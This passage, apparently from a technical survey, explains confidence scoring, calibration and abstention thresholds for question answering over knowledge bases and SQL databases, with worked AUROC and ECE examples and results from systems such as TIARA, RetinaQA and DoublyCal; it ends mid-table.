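Restriction can also change which allowed answer gets the highest probability. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three binary digits at random under the rule that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid sequences 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of one third. Step-by-step restriction gives 100 a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each, because the first digit is still an even choice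 between 0 and 1, and only one valid sequence begins with 1. The general formula in *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that this happens because each sequence has its own series of divisors, which do not cancel when one compares two sequences. In a subgraph, restriction would favour an entity whose name starts differently from all the others.

A system can still restrict its output. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that restricting the final answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones. However, the answer's score can become less trustworthy even when the answer improves. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), which is about recommending services, measured consistently lower entropy under restriction, so the model appeared more certain. That result doesn't show how large the effect is on graph answers, which a developer can check by recording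 both the restricted and the original probabilities.

A low α can mean that the model doubts its answer, but it can also result from formatting. Reddy and colleagues found that α can be close to zero simply because the model would have begun with ordinary prose, such as "The answer is", when the required format starts with a bracket. They let the model write an unrestricted draft first and then produce the restricted answer with the draft in view, which raised average accuracy on mathematics and logic problems from 32.9% to 43.5%. Drafting first should also make the score more meaningful, because α would then reflect doubt about the content rather than the format.

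### Two tests of a score

A useful score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random numbers have 0.5. Consider eight answers:

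| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | no |
| 4 | 0.80 | yes |
| 5 | 0.70 | yes |
| 6 | 0.65 | no |
| 7 | 0.60 | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | no |

Pairing each of the four right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 14 of them. In the other two, answers 4 and 5 are right but score lower than answer 3, which is wrong and has a score of 0.85. AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875.

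The other test is calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

`ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|`

The eight answers can be split into two bins, one for scores above 0.75 and one for the rest. The four answers in the upper bin have an average confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.125. The four in the lower bin have an average confidence of 0.625 and an accuracy of 0.25, a gap of 0.375. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. Researchers often use ten bins, which requires far more than eight answers.

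ECE can improve while AUROC stays the same or gets worse. Subtracting 0.25 from every score in the table, and moving the boundary between the bins down to 0.5 to match, halves ECE to 0.125. AUROC does not change, because the order is the same. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 brings ECE down to zero, since half the answers are right, but AUROC falls to 0.5 and no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. Ranking matters most for withholding answers, because the developer can move the threshold to suit any scale. Calibration matters when somebody reads the score as a probability, for example to apply Kalai and colleagues' rule of answering only when more than 90% sure.

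Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (2024) rescales the model's probability for a query instead of asking the model about it. Entezari Maleki and colleagues report that this calibrates better than asking. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled answers to turn one or more raw scores into a calibrated one. The resulting score beat existing ones across various datasets and models, although the best type of classifier depended on the task. A developer would have to label some answers before doing the same for a private knowledge base.

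### How the scores compare

Gabriel and Wang tested several confidence scores on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered without documents or a knowledge base. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
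| Agreement with ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement with ten samples, matching strings | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence scored higher than agreement by meaning on both datasets, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe it as matching sampling, with about one eleventh of the computation for generation. They did not test the probability of the whole answer, so the product or geometric mean of the token probabilities might have done just as well. Grouping answers by meaning hardly improved on matching strings, probably because the answers were short.

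Stated confidence was the worst score for ranking answers in this experiment, and it has also been poorly calibrated elsewhere. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted six models to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, again without retrieved facts. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions in five domains, Llama-3.1-70B was right only 33% of the time when its stated confidence was 80%. Smaller models were often more confident than larger ones from the same family. This overconfidence led the researchers to train a model, ConfQA, to indicate when it is unsure.

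They also asked each question 20 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the score, which was close to perfectly calibrated on CRAG. The results for obscure entities, which are common in private knowledge bases, are less clear. On simple questions drawn from DBpedia and the film database IMDb, stated confidence was better calibrated for famous entities than for obscure ones, but on CRAG the pattern was reversed.

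Token probabilities work better as confidence scores on some tasks than on others. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested up to 20 models on long answers to scientific questions and found that only agreement by meaning was consistently calibrated. With SQL, however, token probabilities did better than agreement. This is probably because a long explanation can be worded in many ways, so its token probabilities partly measure the choice of words. Queries and entity names can be worded in far fewer ways, so the SQL result is the better guide for knowledge bases.

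Retrieved passages can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested stated confidence in four open models that received passages from Wikipedia. Averaged over four question sets, every model had an ECE above 0.4, and AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68. In a controlled test with two of the models, adding irrelevant passages to the one that held the answer made the models more confident on average and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the added passages contradicted the correct one, confidence stayed about the same but calibration got much worse. These tests used passages rather than triples, but a similar effect seems likely with knowledge bases, because a retrieved subgraph also surrounds the useful triple with many others. The PopQA and TriviaQA results can't show this effect because those prompts contained only the question.

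### Wrong answers given with high confidence

All of these scores miss errors that the model makes confidently. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes many of these errors to false facts the model learned in training. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both describe models that give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can answer correctly when the prompt is different.

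In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues studied how well existing methods catch such errors. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again with different phrasing, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. A third group contained errors where the model never got the answer right but sometimes expressed doubt.

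When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were in the uncertain group. After an instruction was added inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% of the errors, semantic illusions made up 64% and the uncertain group rose to 32%. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed an average of 34.2% of the confabulations before the change and 50.4% of those that remained after it.

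The 50.4% miss rate applies to only 4% of the errors, and the detectors varied widely. They missed 35.9% of the far more common semantic illusions, so they missed roughly 37% across both kinds of confident error. A miss rate also depends on each detector's threshold, since a detector that flags every answer has a miss rate of zero. The change between the two conditions is more informative. When a model can abstain, it withholds many of its doubtful answers, and the remaining errors are harder for a confidence score to find. A developer whose graph system already allows "unknown" should therefore test a score on that system's own answers, since results from a model that always had to answer may look too good.

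Kim and colleagues found that signals from inside the model, such as its internal activations, detected confabulations better than the wording of its answers or their consistency across samples. Developers can use these signals only if they have access to the model's internals. Repeated sampling is particularly poor at detecting errors the model makes consistently, because a model that always treats "designer" as "illustrator" will name *The BFG* in every sample.

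The studies of answers from memory also count an answer as correct if it is true, whether or not a knowledge base supports it. If a model learned *Matilda* in training, it may give that answer high token probabilities and repeat it in every sample. A score that works well on PopQA could therefore be just as high for an answer from memory as for one taken from the graph.

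## Where to set the cut-off, and what it costs

A threshold withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones, so the best place for it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

`p × 1 − (1 − p) × c`

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the system should answer when p exceeds 0.5. If it does three times as much harm, the cut-off rises to 0.75. The confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues are the same rule in reverse, with the target chosen first. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

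Abstaining can also earn points. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) tests systems that write SQL and gives a full point for declining a question that the database cannot answer. If q is the probability that a question is unanswerable, abstaining has an expected score of q, and the cut-off becomes (c + q)/(1 + c). With c at 3 and q at 0.2, the system should answer only when p exceeds 0.8.

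### Answer rate against error

Both formulas assume that the confidence score is a true probability, which raw scores seldom are. A developer can instead try several thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one with the highest total. The table shows this for the eight answers used earlier to explain AUROC, four right and four wrong.

| Threshold | Answers given | Answer rate | Error among answered | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 3 |
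|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 100% | 50% | 0 | −8 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 88% | 43% | 1 | −5 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 75% | 33% | 2 | −2 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 63% | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 38% | 33% | 1 | −1 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 25% | 0% | 2 | 2 |

The best threshold is 0.70 when c is 1 and 0.90 when c is 3. Both are higher than the formula's 0.5 and 0.75 because these scores are overconfident. Raising the threshold can also increase the error rate. Going from 0.70 to 0.85 withholds two right answers but keeps the wrong one at 0.85, so the error rate rises from 20% to 33%. With only eight answers, one confident mistake can move the best threshold far, so a developer needs hundreds of labelled questions to choose one reliably.

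If a threshold withheld W wrong answers and R right ones, it changed the total by c × W − R, so it was worth having if c is greater than R/W.

We can do this calculation for a strict form of sample agreement using the results in *TrustSQL*. GPT-3.5 wrote five queries per question, and the system answered only if all five agreed. On answerable questions about flights, a single query was right 81.5% of the time and wrong 18.5%. Requiring agreement reduced wrong answers to about 3% of questions and right answers to 34.5%. The system lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if c is above 3. On the other three datasets, the break-even value of c was between 1.1 and 2.9.

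Half the questions in each *TrustSQL* test set are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 50% whatever the penalty c for wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried 14 methods on four datasets, and with c set to 10, only two of the 56 results beat 50%. One of those came from a system that wrote a single correct query and abstained on every other question. A score that rewards abstaining should therefore be reported with the answer rate.

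No threshold can produce right answers that the system never generated. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, uses this as a feasibility test before any work on confidence. If a share A of all outputs is right, then accuracy at answer rate r cannot exceed A/r. This limit applies to any task. On CWQ, 21.7% of Llama-4-Scout's outputs were right, so reducing its error among answered questions to 10% would mean withholding about 76% of outputs, even with a perfect confidence score. On WebQSP, where 47.9% were right, it would mean withholding about 47%.

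A developer can move an external threshold when errors become more or less harmful. Training a model to abstain usually sets a fixed tolerance for errors instead, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes a training method that lets the user state the confidence target in the prompt.

### How GrailQAbility was built

GrailQAbility, the version of GrailQA with unanswerable questions, lets researchers measure how a confidence threshold affects those questions. Patidar and colleagues created it by deleting parts of Freebase until a third of the questions had no answer.

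The researchers deleted entity types first, then relations, then entities and finally single facts. The order matters because deleting a type also removes its relations and every entity that has no other type, and deleting a relation or an entity removes all its triples. Popular types and relations had a lower chance of deletion, since a real knowledge base is less likely to lack them. The researchers considered deleting only elements that some question still needed.

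GrailQA lists answers without the triples that lead to them, so the researchers reran each query to recover those paths. After each deletion, a program removed every answer whose path had broken. It labelled a question with no answers left NK ("no knowledge") if its query used something that no longer existed, and NA ("no answer") otherwise. Each of the four kinds of deletion continued until it had made about 8.25% of the questions unanswerable.

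The finished dataset has 50,507 questions. Its test set has 6,808 answerable questions, 2,162 labelled NK and 1,196 labelled NA. The one-third share of unanswerable questions follows earlier datasets and does not estimate how often real users ask such questions.

### What thresholds did to the first three systems

Patidar and colleagues tested three systems from 2021 and 2022, all built on models that are tiny by current standards. RnG-KBQA follows paths from the topic entity, turns them into candidate queries, ranks these and passes the best to a T5 model, which writes the final query. TIARA also gives its T5 model a list of relevant types and relations, and restricts the names in the query to those that exist in the knowledge base. ReTraCk retrieves types and relations and uses grammar rules to assemble them into a query.

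The researchers added two thresholds to each system, one on the entity linker's score and one on the score of the finished query, and tuned both on validation questions. If either score fell below its threshold, the system returned NK. They also trained one version of each system on answerable questions only and another on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Each cell below gives the result without thresholds, then with them.

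| System and training | Unanswerable questions given an invented answer (%) | Exact match, unanswerable (%) | Exact match, answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA, answerable only | 41.0 → 29.2 | 9.0 → 41.8 | 79.2 → 74.1 |
| TIARA, mixed | 13.2 → 8.7 | 52.3 → 69.8 | 78.3 → 74.0 |
| RnG-KBQA, answerable only | 59.9 → 45.5 | 5.7 → 33.6 | 74.2 → 68.5 |
| RnG-KBQA, mixed | 13.6 → 10.2 | 59.4 → 67.2 | 72.6 → 68.1 |
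| ReTraCk, answerable only | 32.8 → 26.8 | 27.1 → 33.4 | 62.4 → 61.2 |
| ReTraCk, mixed | 17.2 → 14.9 | 54.7 → 55.5 | 57.3 → 57.1 |

Exact match is the share of questions for which the system produced the correct query, or NK where no correct query exists. The invented-answer column is 100 minus the average reported answer F1, as a percentage, on unanswerable questions. F1 on each of these questions is 1 if the system returns nothing and 0 if it returns anything, so the column shows the share that received an invented answer. A few of these answers would have been right in the complete Freebase.

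For TIARA trained only on answerable questions, the thresholds raised exact match on unanswerable questions from 9.0% to 41.8% and lowered it on answerable ones from 79.2% to 74.1%. With them, TIARA got about 1,100 more unanswerable test questions right and about 350 fewer answerable ones.

The gain looks smaller from the user's side, because invented answers fell by only 11.8 percentage points, about 400 questions. In most of the other cases, the user would have received no answer either way, since TIARA had written a wrong query that returned nothing and the thresholds only changed its output from an empty result to NK.

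Mixed training offered a much better trade-off. Without any threshold, it cut TIARA's invented answers from 41.0% to 13.2% of unanswerable questions and lowered exact match on answerable ones by 0.9 points. Adding thresholds to the mixed-trained model then avoided about 150 more invented answers but lost about 290 right queries. By the R/W rule, this is worthwhile only if c is about 2 or more. The true break-even value is lower, because the thresholds also withheld some wrong answers to answerable questions, which are not included in the published figures.

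The effect of thresholds on overall exact match also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If thresholds changed TIARA's exact match on answerable and unanswerable questions by the same amounts in other mixtures, they would raise its overall exact match only when more than about 13% of questions were unanswerable, or 20% after mixed training. For the mixed-trained RnG-KBQA, the break-even share is about 37%, which is more than GrailQAbility contains, and its overall exact match fell from 68.2% to 67.8%. When WebQSP was built, 18% of the source questions were set aside because annotators could not write complete queries for them. If that share is typical of real questions, these thresholds would be close to break-even on overall exact match. However, this measure treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention, so the case for thresholds is stronger where wrong answers do more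 harm.

The query thresholds were oddly strict. For RnG-KBQA, the score was perplexity, which is normally 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. After training on answerable questions only, the tuned cut-off was 1.0030, so the tokens of a query needed a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.997. After mixed training, the cut-off was 1.0230, or a mean of about 0.978.

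Fine-tuning seems to cause this crowding near 1. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to pick the database tables and columns that a question needs. Its token probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong choices, and Chen and colleagues concluded that scores based on these probabilities are useless for the task. Part of the effect may come from restricting the model to tokens that occur in table names, which inflates probabilities. The RnG-KBQA results suggest that such scores still have some use for graph queries, since a threshold set in the third decimal place separated some good queries from bad ones. But a threshold that fine will probably need retuning after every change to the model.

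### Abstentions for the wrong reason

Thresholds help when the knowledge base lacks something the query has to mention, but hurt when it lacks only a fact. The table shows TIARA's exact-match scores for each kind of missing item, first without thresholds and then with them.

| Missing from the base | Trained on answerable only (%) | Mixed training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A type | 0.0 → 56.5 | 50.6 → 80.3 |
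| A relation | 0.0 → 48.7 | 40.5 → 77.1 |
| An entity named in the question | 0.0 → 62.6 | 52.5 → 84.6 |
| A fact | 26.3 → 20.9 | 63.7 → 53.4 |

Suppose the knowledge base has the relation "illustrator" but no triple about what Blake illustrated. The correct output is the illustrator query with an empty result. If the query scores below the threshold, the system returns NK instead, which wrongly implies that the base has no way to record illustrators. Answer F1 still counts NK as correct because, like the empty result, it gives the user no answer.

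On questions with a missing fact, thresholds raised RnG-KBQA's answer F1 from 46.0 to 58.6 but lowered its exact match from 16.8% to 13.9%. After mixed training, F1 rose from 82.4 to 86.0 and exact match fell from 39.1% to 32.5%. RnG-KBQA builds its candidate queries from paths in the data. A missing triple breaks the path, so the right query does not appear among the candidates, and the model tends to label the unfamiliar input NK. TIARA can still write the right query because it also receives a list of relations.

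Someone who only wants to avoid invented answers can ignore the difference between a missing fact and a missing relation. It matters to whoever maintains the knowledge base, because they fix a missing fact by adding a triple and a missing relation by changing the schema. It also matters to a user who can learn something from the answer "no such record", such as a doctor checking whether a patient has any recorded allergies.

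### Ranking candidate queries instead of writing one

Two later systems choose among candidate queries and apply a threshold to the top candidate's score. Pangu builds queries step by step, using a language model to score partial queries and extending the best, while RetinaQA scores complete queries. The 2024 paper on *RetinaQA* argues that a model trained to tell right queries from wrong ones gives better-calibrated scores than a model trained to write them.

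RetinaQA collects its candidates in two ways. It follows paths of up to two triples from the topic entity and keeps the ten best resulting queries. Separately, a T5 model writes a sketch, which is a query with blanks:

`(AND [type] (JOIN (R [relation]) [entity]))`

A retriever supplies the ten most relevant types and ten most relevant relations, and a program fills the blanks in every way the schema allows. The sketches don't depend on the data, so they can produce the illustrator query even if Blake's triple is missing. Another T5 model then scores each candidate query against the question. If the best score is below the threshold, RetinaQA returns NK. Otherwise it runs the top-scoring query and returns NA if the result is empty.

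Each route finds queries the other misses. For questions with a missing fact or intermediate entity, the right query was among the candidates 77.3% of the time with both routes, but 12.3% without the sketch route. For answerable questions that use unfamiliar relations or types, removing the path route lowered the figure from 76.5% to 60.8%.

The next table compares the systems after mixed training, again first without thresholds and then with them. TIARA appears twice because the RetinaQA paper reran it.

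| System | Unanswerable questions given an invented answer (%) | Exact match, unanswerable (%) | Exact match, answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaQA | 35.0 → 7.6 | 40.1 → 82.1 | 77.0 → 75.2 |
| Pangu | 78.1 → 19.7 | 13.9 → 55.0 | 73.5 → 71.6 |
| TIARA, later run | 10.2 → 8.8 | 62.2 → 66.7 | 68.3 → 67.0 |
| TIARA, original run | 13.2 → 8.7 | 52.3 → 69.8 | 78.3 → 74.0 |

The two sets of TIARA results differ by up to 10 points. The gap after thresholding is larger on unanswerable questions when the model is trained only on answerable ones, with 24.2% exact match in the later run and 41.8% in the original. The later run used the same entity linker for every system and applied a threshold only to the query. Either the missing entity threshold or the different linker may explain part of the gap, but no experiment separates their effects.

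RetinaQA's threshold withheld answers to 637 answerable questions, but exact match fell by only 1.8 points, so only about 122 of the withheld queries were right. On the unanswerable questions, it prevented about 920 invented answers. The threshold is therefore worth using even if a wrong answer does far less harm than a right one does good. No threshold could have fixed most of RetinaQA's remaining errors on answerable questions. In 70% of them, the right query was not among the candidates, usually because of the entity linker.

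With its threshold, RetinaQA invented an answer for 7.6% of unanswerable questions, slightly less than TIARA's 8.7%. The gap in exact match was much larger, 82.1% against 69.8%, because RetinaQA is much better at abstaining for the right reason. On questions with a missing fact, its exact match was 76.1%, compared with about 53% for TIARA in either run and 1% for Pangu, which follows existing triples at every step.

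RetinaQA also depended less on having unanswerable questions to train on. When trained only on answerable questions and used with a threshold, it reached 71.2% exact match on unanswerable ones and gave invented answers to 13.0% of them. This is useful when a developer lacks real unanswerable questions to train on, although tuning the threshold still requires some.

### Unfamiliar questions

A low confidence score may mean that the knowledge base lacks something or that the question is unlike those in the training data, and a threshold does not distinguish between the two. For TIARA trained on answerable questions, thresholds lowered exact match by 4.2 points on familiar kinds of answerable question and by 6.4 points on answerable questions involving relations or types absent from training.

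Mixed training has a similar side effect. Before any threshold was applied, it raised TIARA's exact match on familiar answerable questions from 86.8% to 87.3%, but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 73.9% to 69.6%. ReTraCk lost 11 points on the unfamiliar ones. After training on unanswerable examples, the systems more often returned NK for relations that were in the knowledge base but not in their training data.

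Unanswerable questions are also harder to recognise when the missing element was not missing in similar training questions. TIARA with mixed training and thresholds scored 62.0% exact match on these questions, compared with 78.7% when similar training questions had lacked the same element. The hardest cases combined something familiar with something missing. For example, a system trained on many answerable questions about "writer" might treat a question about who wrote the book that Blake illustrated as answerable, even though "illustrator" is missing. RnG-KBQA scored 71.0% on such mixed questions, compared with 86.7% when everything in the query was unfamiliar.

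The same problem appears with ordinary databases. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, scored each query by its least certain token and trained a simple classifier to reject doubtful queries. On databases that T5-3B had not seen in training, the classifier caught 82% of the model's errors, but by their calculation the share of questions answered correctly fell from 70.9% to 26.5%. On a clinical dataset that included unanswerable questions but otherwise differed little from the training data, it caught 92% of errors and the share fell only from 71.2% to 62.6%.

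Their definitions leave the size of the losses uncertain. The losses are about 44 and 9 points if the rate they subtract is a share of all queries, but about 19 and 2.5 points if it is a share of the rejected queries. The first loss is much larger than the second either way. They also found that low confidence was a more reliable sign of an unanswerable question than of a wrong query for an answerable one, so a threshold tested mainly on unanswerable questions will look better than it is.

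### A new knowledge base with few examples

Most developers have far fewer training questions for their own knowledge base than GrailQAbility's 35,000. Sawhney and colleagues studied this case by training on WebQSP and then allowing only 100 labelled questions, half of them unanswerable, from the target set. Under these conditions, RetinaQA produced the right query for only 26.0% of answerable GrailQAbility questions.

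Their own system, FUn-FuSIC, used the 2023 version of GPT-4 to write a query and revise it up to four times. After each attempt, it checked the query for problems. Some problems were conclusive, such as a syntax error or a relation that does not exist. Others only raised suspicion, such as an empty result or a mismatch between the question and the query translated back into English. FUn-FuSIC returned the first query that passed every check.

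If no query does, the system takes a vote among those that passed at least one of the weaker checks. It returns a non-empty answer only if more than half of these queries produce it. Otherwise it accepts a query with an empty result, or returns NK if there is none. The cut-off is a share of votes rather than a level of confidence, and it needs no tuning on labelled questions.

To test the majority cut-off, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary vote, in which the most common answer wins however little support it has. On a small sample of 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, this raised the share of answerable questions that got the right query from 46% to 52%, but it also raised the share of unanswerable questions that got an invented answer from 10% to 36%. Requiring a majority therefore lost three right queries and prevented 13 invented answers.

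On the full test of 500 GrailQAbility questions, FUn-FuSIC got 60.2% of queries right, compared with 48.2% for a version of its predecessor that allowed NK but made no revisions. Both gave invented answers to about 20% of the unanswerable questions. As with RetinaQA, much of the improvement came from abstaining for the right reason. On a second target set, GraphQAbility, however, the share of invented answers fell from 17.2% to 13.5%.

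### Declining before writing a query

These knowledge-base systems are now dated, since the newest model among them is GPT-4 from 2023. Recent research on when to decline to answer has focused on SQL databases, where the problem is much the same. *Query Carefully* (2025), for instance, adds unanswerable questions to a benchmark on a database of cancer biomarkers.

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a question is answerable before the language model writes anything. The model is given the question and the database schema, and a small separate network, called a probe, turns the model's internal activations at a middle layer into a probability that the question is answerable. The system refuses if that probability is below a threshold. The language model stays unchanged, and training the probe takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one GPU.

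With Qwen-3-8B, the probe's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions averaged 88.8% over four datasets. Using agreement among ten sampled answers scored 70.0%, but the researchers compared the wording of queries rather than their results, which probably understates that method. Asking DeepSeek-Chat, a larger model, whether each question was answerable scored 83.2% with no training. The probe adds about 2 milliseconds per question, whereas sampling needs ten full runs.

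The averages don't show how many answerable questions the system refuses. On one dataset, the best version had a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 77.2%. If these figures describe refusals, the system refused nearly all the unanswerable questions, but about 23% of the questions it refused were answerable. A developer can set the threshold so that the system refuses less often, but it will then answer more of the unanswerable questions.

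Applying the probe to a knowledge base would pose two further difficulties. A database schema often fits in a prompt, but Freebase has thousands of relations, so the prompt would contain only the retrieved ones, and the probe could flag a retrieval failure as a gap in the base. The probe also has no access to the data, so it cannot detect a missing fact, and the system would still have to run the query and accept an empty result. Ren and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fails when columns have similar meanings, such as revenue and gross profit, or when a question joins several tables. Question answering over knowledge bases already has similar trouble with relations such as "writer" and "illustrator" and with multi-hop questions. The probe also needs retraining for each new domain.

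The system built by Chen and colleagues abstains slightly later, while the model is choosing tables and columns. They compared the model's list with the correct one and marked each token where it first went wrong. More than 90% of faulty lists had only one or two such tokens, and correcting them fixed the whole list. The system therefore tries to detect these tokens from the model's internal layers, with a statistical guarantee, and then either abstains or asks the user to choose. With a person's help, it made almost no mistakes in choosing tables and columns.

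Asking the user to clarify may often be better than abstaining, since it can save an answer that a threshold would withhold. *ABISS* (2026) tested ten models on nearly 6,000 ambiguous or unanswerable database questions, and they lost the most points by answering when they should have asked. They often failed to detect that a question was ambiguous. A user who asks for Blake's books could mean those he wrote or those he illustrated, and a model that identifies only one reading may answer with high enough confidence to pass the threshold.

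## Making confidence depend on the retrieved facts

A confidence score based only on the final answer can be misleading when retrieval is incomplete or wrong. A model that receives the same faulty facts each time may assign high token probabilities to a wrong answer and repeat it in every sample.

### Stable answers from a bad retrieval

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The gold answer is Seti I. The retriever matched the question to Ramesses II, whose temple is adjacent, and collected facts about him. The model then answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

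A formula shows why more samples would not have helped:

`P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, facts) × P(facts | question)`

The sum runs over every set of facts the retriever might return. If the retriever always returns the same set, the sum has only one term. Repeated sampling then measures how consistently the model answers from those facts, but not whether the retriever returned the right ones. Token probabilities have the same weakness because the model calculates them from the same prompt.

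Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in and distinguishes two forms. In the first, the retriever keeps returning nothing and the model answers from memory. With the small knowledge base about Quentin Blake, it might answer *Matilda* in every sample. In the second, the retriever keeps returning facts that are consistent with each other but belong to the wrong entity or relation. If the only triple retrieved names Blake as the designer of *The BFG*, the model might give that title as its answer.

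To see how common such errors are, Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from six datasets five times each, using graphs that a program had extracted from text passages. Of 339 wrong answers, 141 (42%) did not vary across the five samples. This share ranged from 8% on a clinical dataset, which had only 12 errors, to 67% on a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions. With ordinary passage retrieval instead of graphs, 59% of 280 wrong answers did not vary. On one dataset, 68% of the passage-retrieval errors still did not vary when Julka took 20 samples instead of five.

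These shares are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also misread correct facts the same way every time, and some gold answers are wrong. Whatever the cause, checking whether five samples agreed could have flagged at most 58% of the errors made with the graph.

Empty retrievals are the easier form to catch. In a stress test on the clinical questions, Julka switched off the system's fallbacks, such as searching by text similarity when the graph search fails. Wrong answers then varied less than right ones, and the AUROC of the variation score fell to 0.23, far worse than chance. All 48 wrong answers that showed no variation came from empty retrievals, which a program can detect from the retriever's log before the model writes anything. If the system must answer from its own knowledge base, it can withhold these answers without losing any that a retrieved triple supports.

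With the fallbacks on, the harder form was more common. Of the 141 errors without variation, 89 had logs, and the retriever had returned facts in all 89. Detecting these errors requires estimating how good the retrieved facts are.

### Scoring the evidence before the answer

Evidence confidence is the chance that a retrieved path leads to a right answer, while answer confidence is the chance that the model's final answer is right. They can differ because the model may misread a good path or correctly ignore a bad one.

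DoublyCal, the system presented in *Double-Calibration*, estimates both. Its evidence is a path of up to four relations that starts at the topic entity, with an optional constraint on the entity at the end. For the question "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", the path "sibling" leads to Spike and Belle, and adding the constraint "gender: male" leaves only Spike.

A path's confidence depends on how many of the entities it reaches, called candidates, are right:

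`evidence confidence = (α + right candidates) / (α + β + all candidates)`

This comes from a Beta-Bernoulli model, in which each candidate has an unknown chance of being right. α and β describe what to assume about that chance before seeing any candidates. DoublyCal sets both to 0.5, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary candidate that is half right.

| Path | Candidates | Right | Calculation | Confidence |
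|---|---|---|---|---|
| sibling | Spike, Belle | 1 of 2 | (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 2) | 0.50 |
| sibling, male | Spike | 1 of 1 | (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) | 0.75 |

Using the plain share of right candidates as the confidence would give the second path a confidence of 1 based on a single example. The formula gives 0.95 to a path with ten right candidates out of ten, so confidence still rises with stronger evidence. In a test on WebQSP, using the plain share raised ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.1 to 13.4 percentage points, but it also raised F1 from 72.6 to 75.3.

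### Predicting the score for a new question

The formula needs the gold answers, so it works only on training questions. For new questions, a small language model, Llama2-7B-Chat, learns to write a path and its confidence together. To make the training examples, a program finds the shortest paths from the topic entity to each gold answer. It then tries adding constraints and keeps those that raise the confidence.

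After learning to imitate these examples, the small model goes through reinforcement learning. Its reward is 85% for usefulness and 15% for calibration. Usefulness is the F1 of a reference path multiplied by the similarity between that path and the generated one. The calibration part is

`max(0, 1 − 2 × |stated confidence − target confidence|)`

where the target is the reference path's confidence multiplied by the same similarity. If a generated path only half matches a reference path with a confidence of 0.75, it should therefore state 0.375.

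For each new question, the small model writes three paths, and a program follows them through the knowledge base. A larger model receives the resulting facts with their confidence scores and returns its answers with a confidence for each. The larger model needs no training and can be one available only through an API.

The small model generates the path and its confidence from the question alone, before the program searches the knowledge base. The confidence therefore reflects how well that kind of path usually works for that kind of question, and does not fall when a particular triple is missing. Suppose the triple linking Snoopy to Spike were missing. The path "sibling" would lead only to Belle, with the same confidence as before. The constraint "male" would prevent this error, because "sibling, male" would lead to nothing, but many questions have no such constraint. *Double-Calibration*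 did not test the system on a graph with deleted triples.

### What the evidence scores changed

The main experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo as the larger model and asked it to state a confidence with each answer. RoG, an earlier method, supplies relation paths without scores. A question counts as a hit if at least one returned answer is right. ECE is in percentage points.

| Evidence given to GPT-3.5-turbo | WebQSP hits (%) | WebQSP ECE | CWQ hits (%) | CWQ ECE |
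|---|---|---|---|---|
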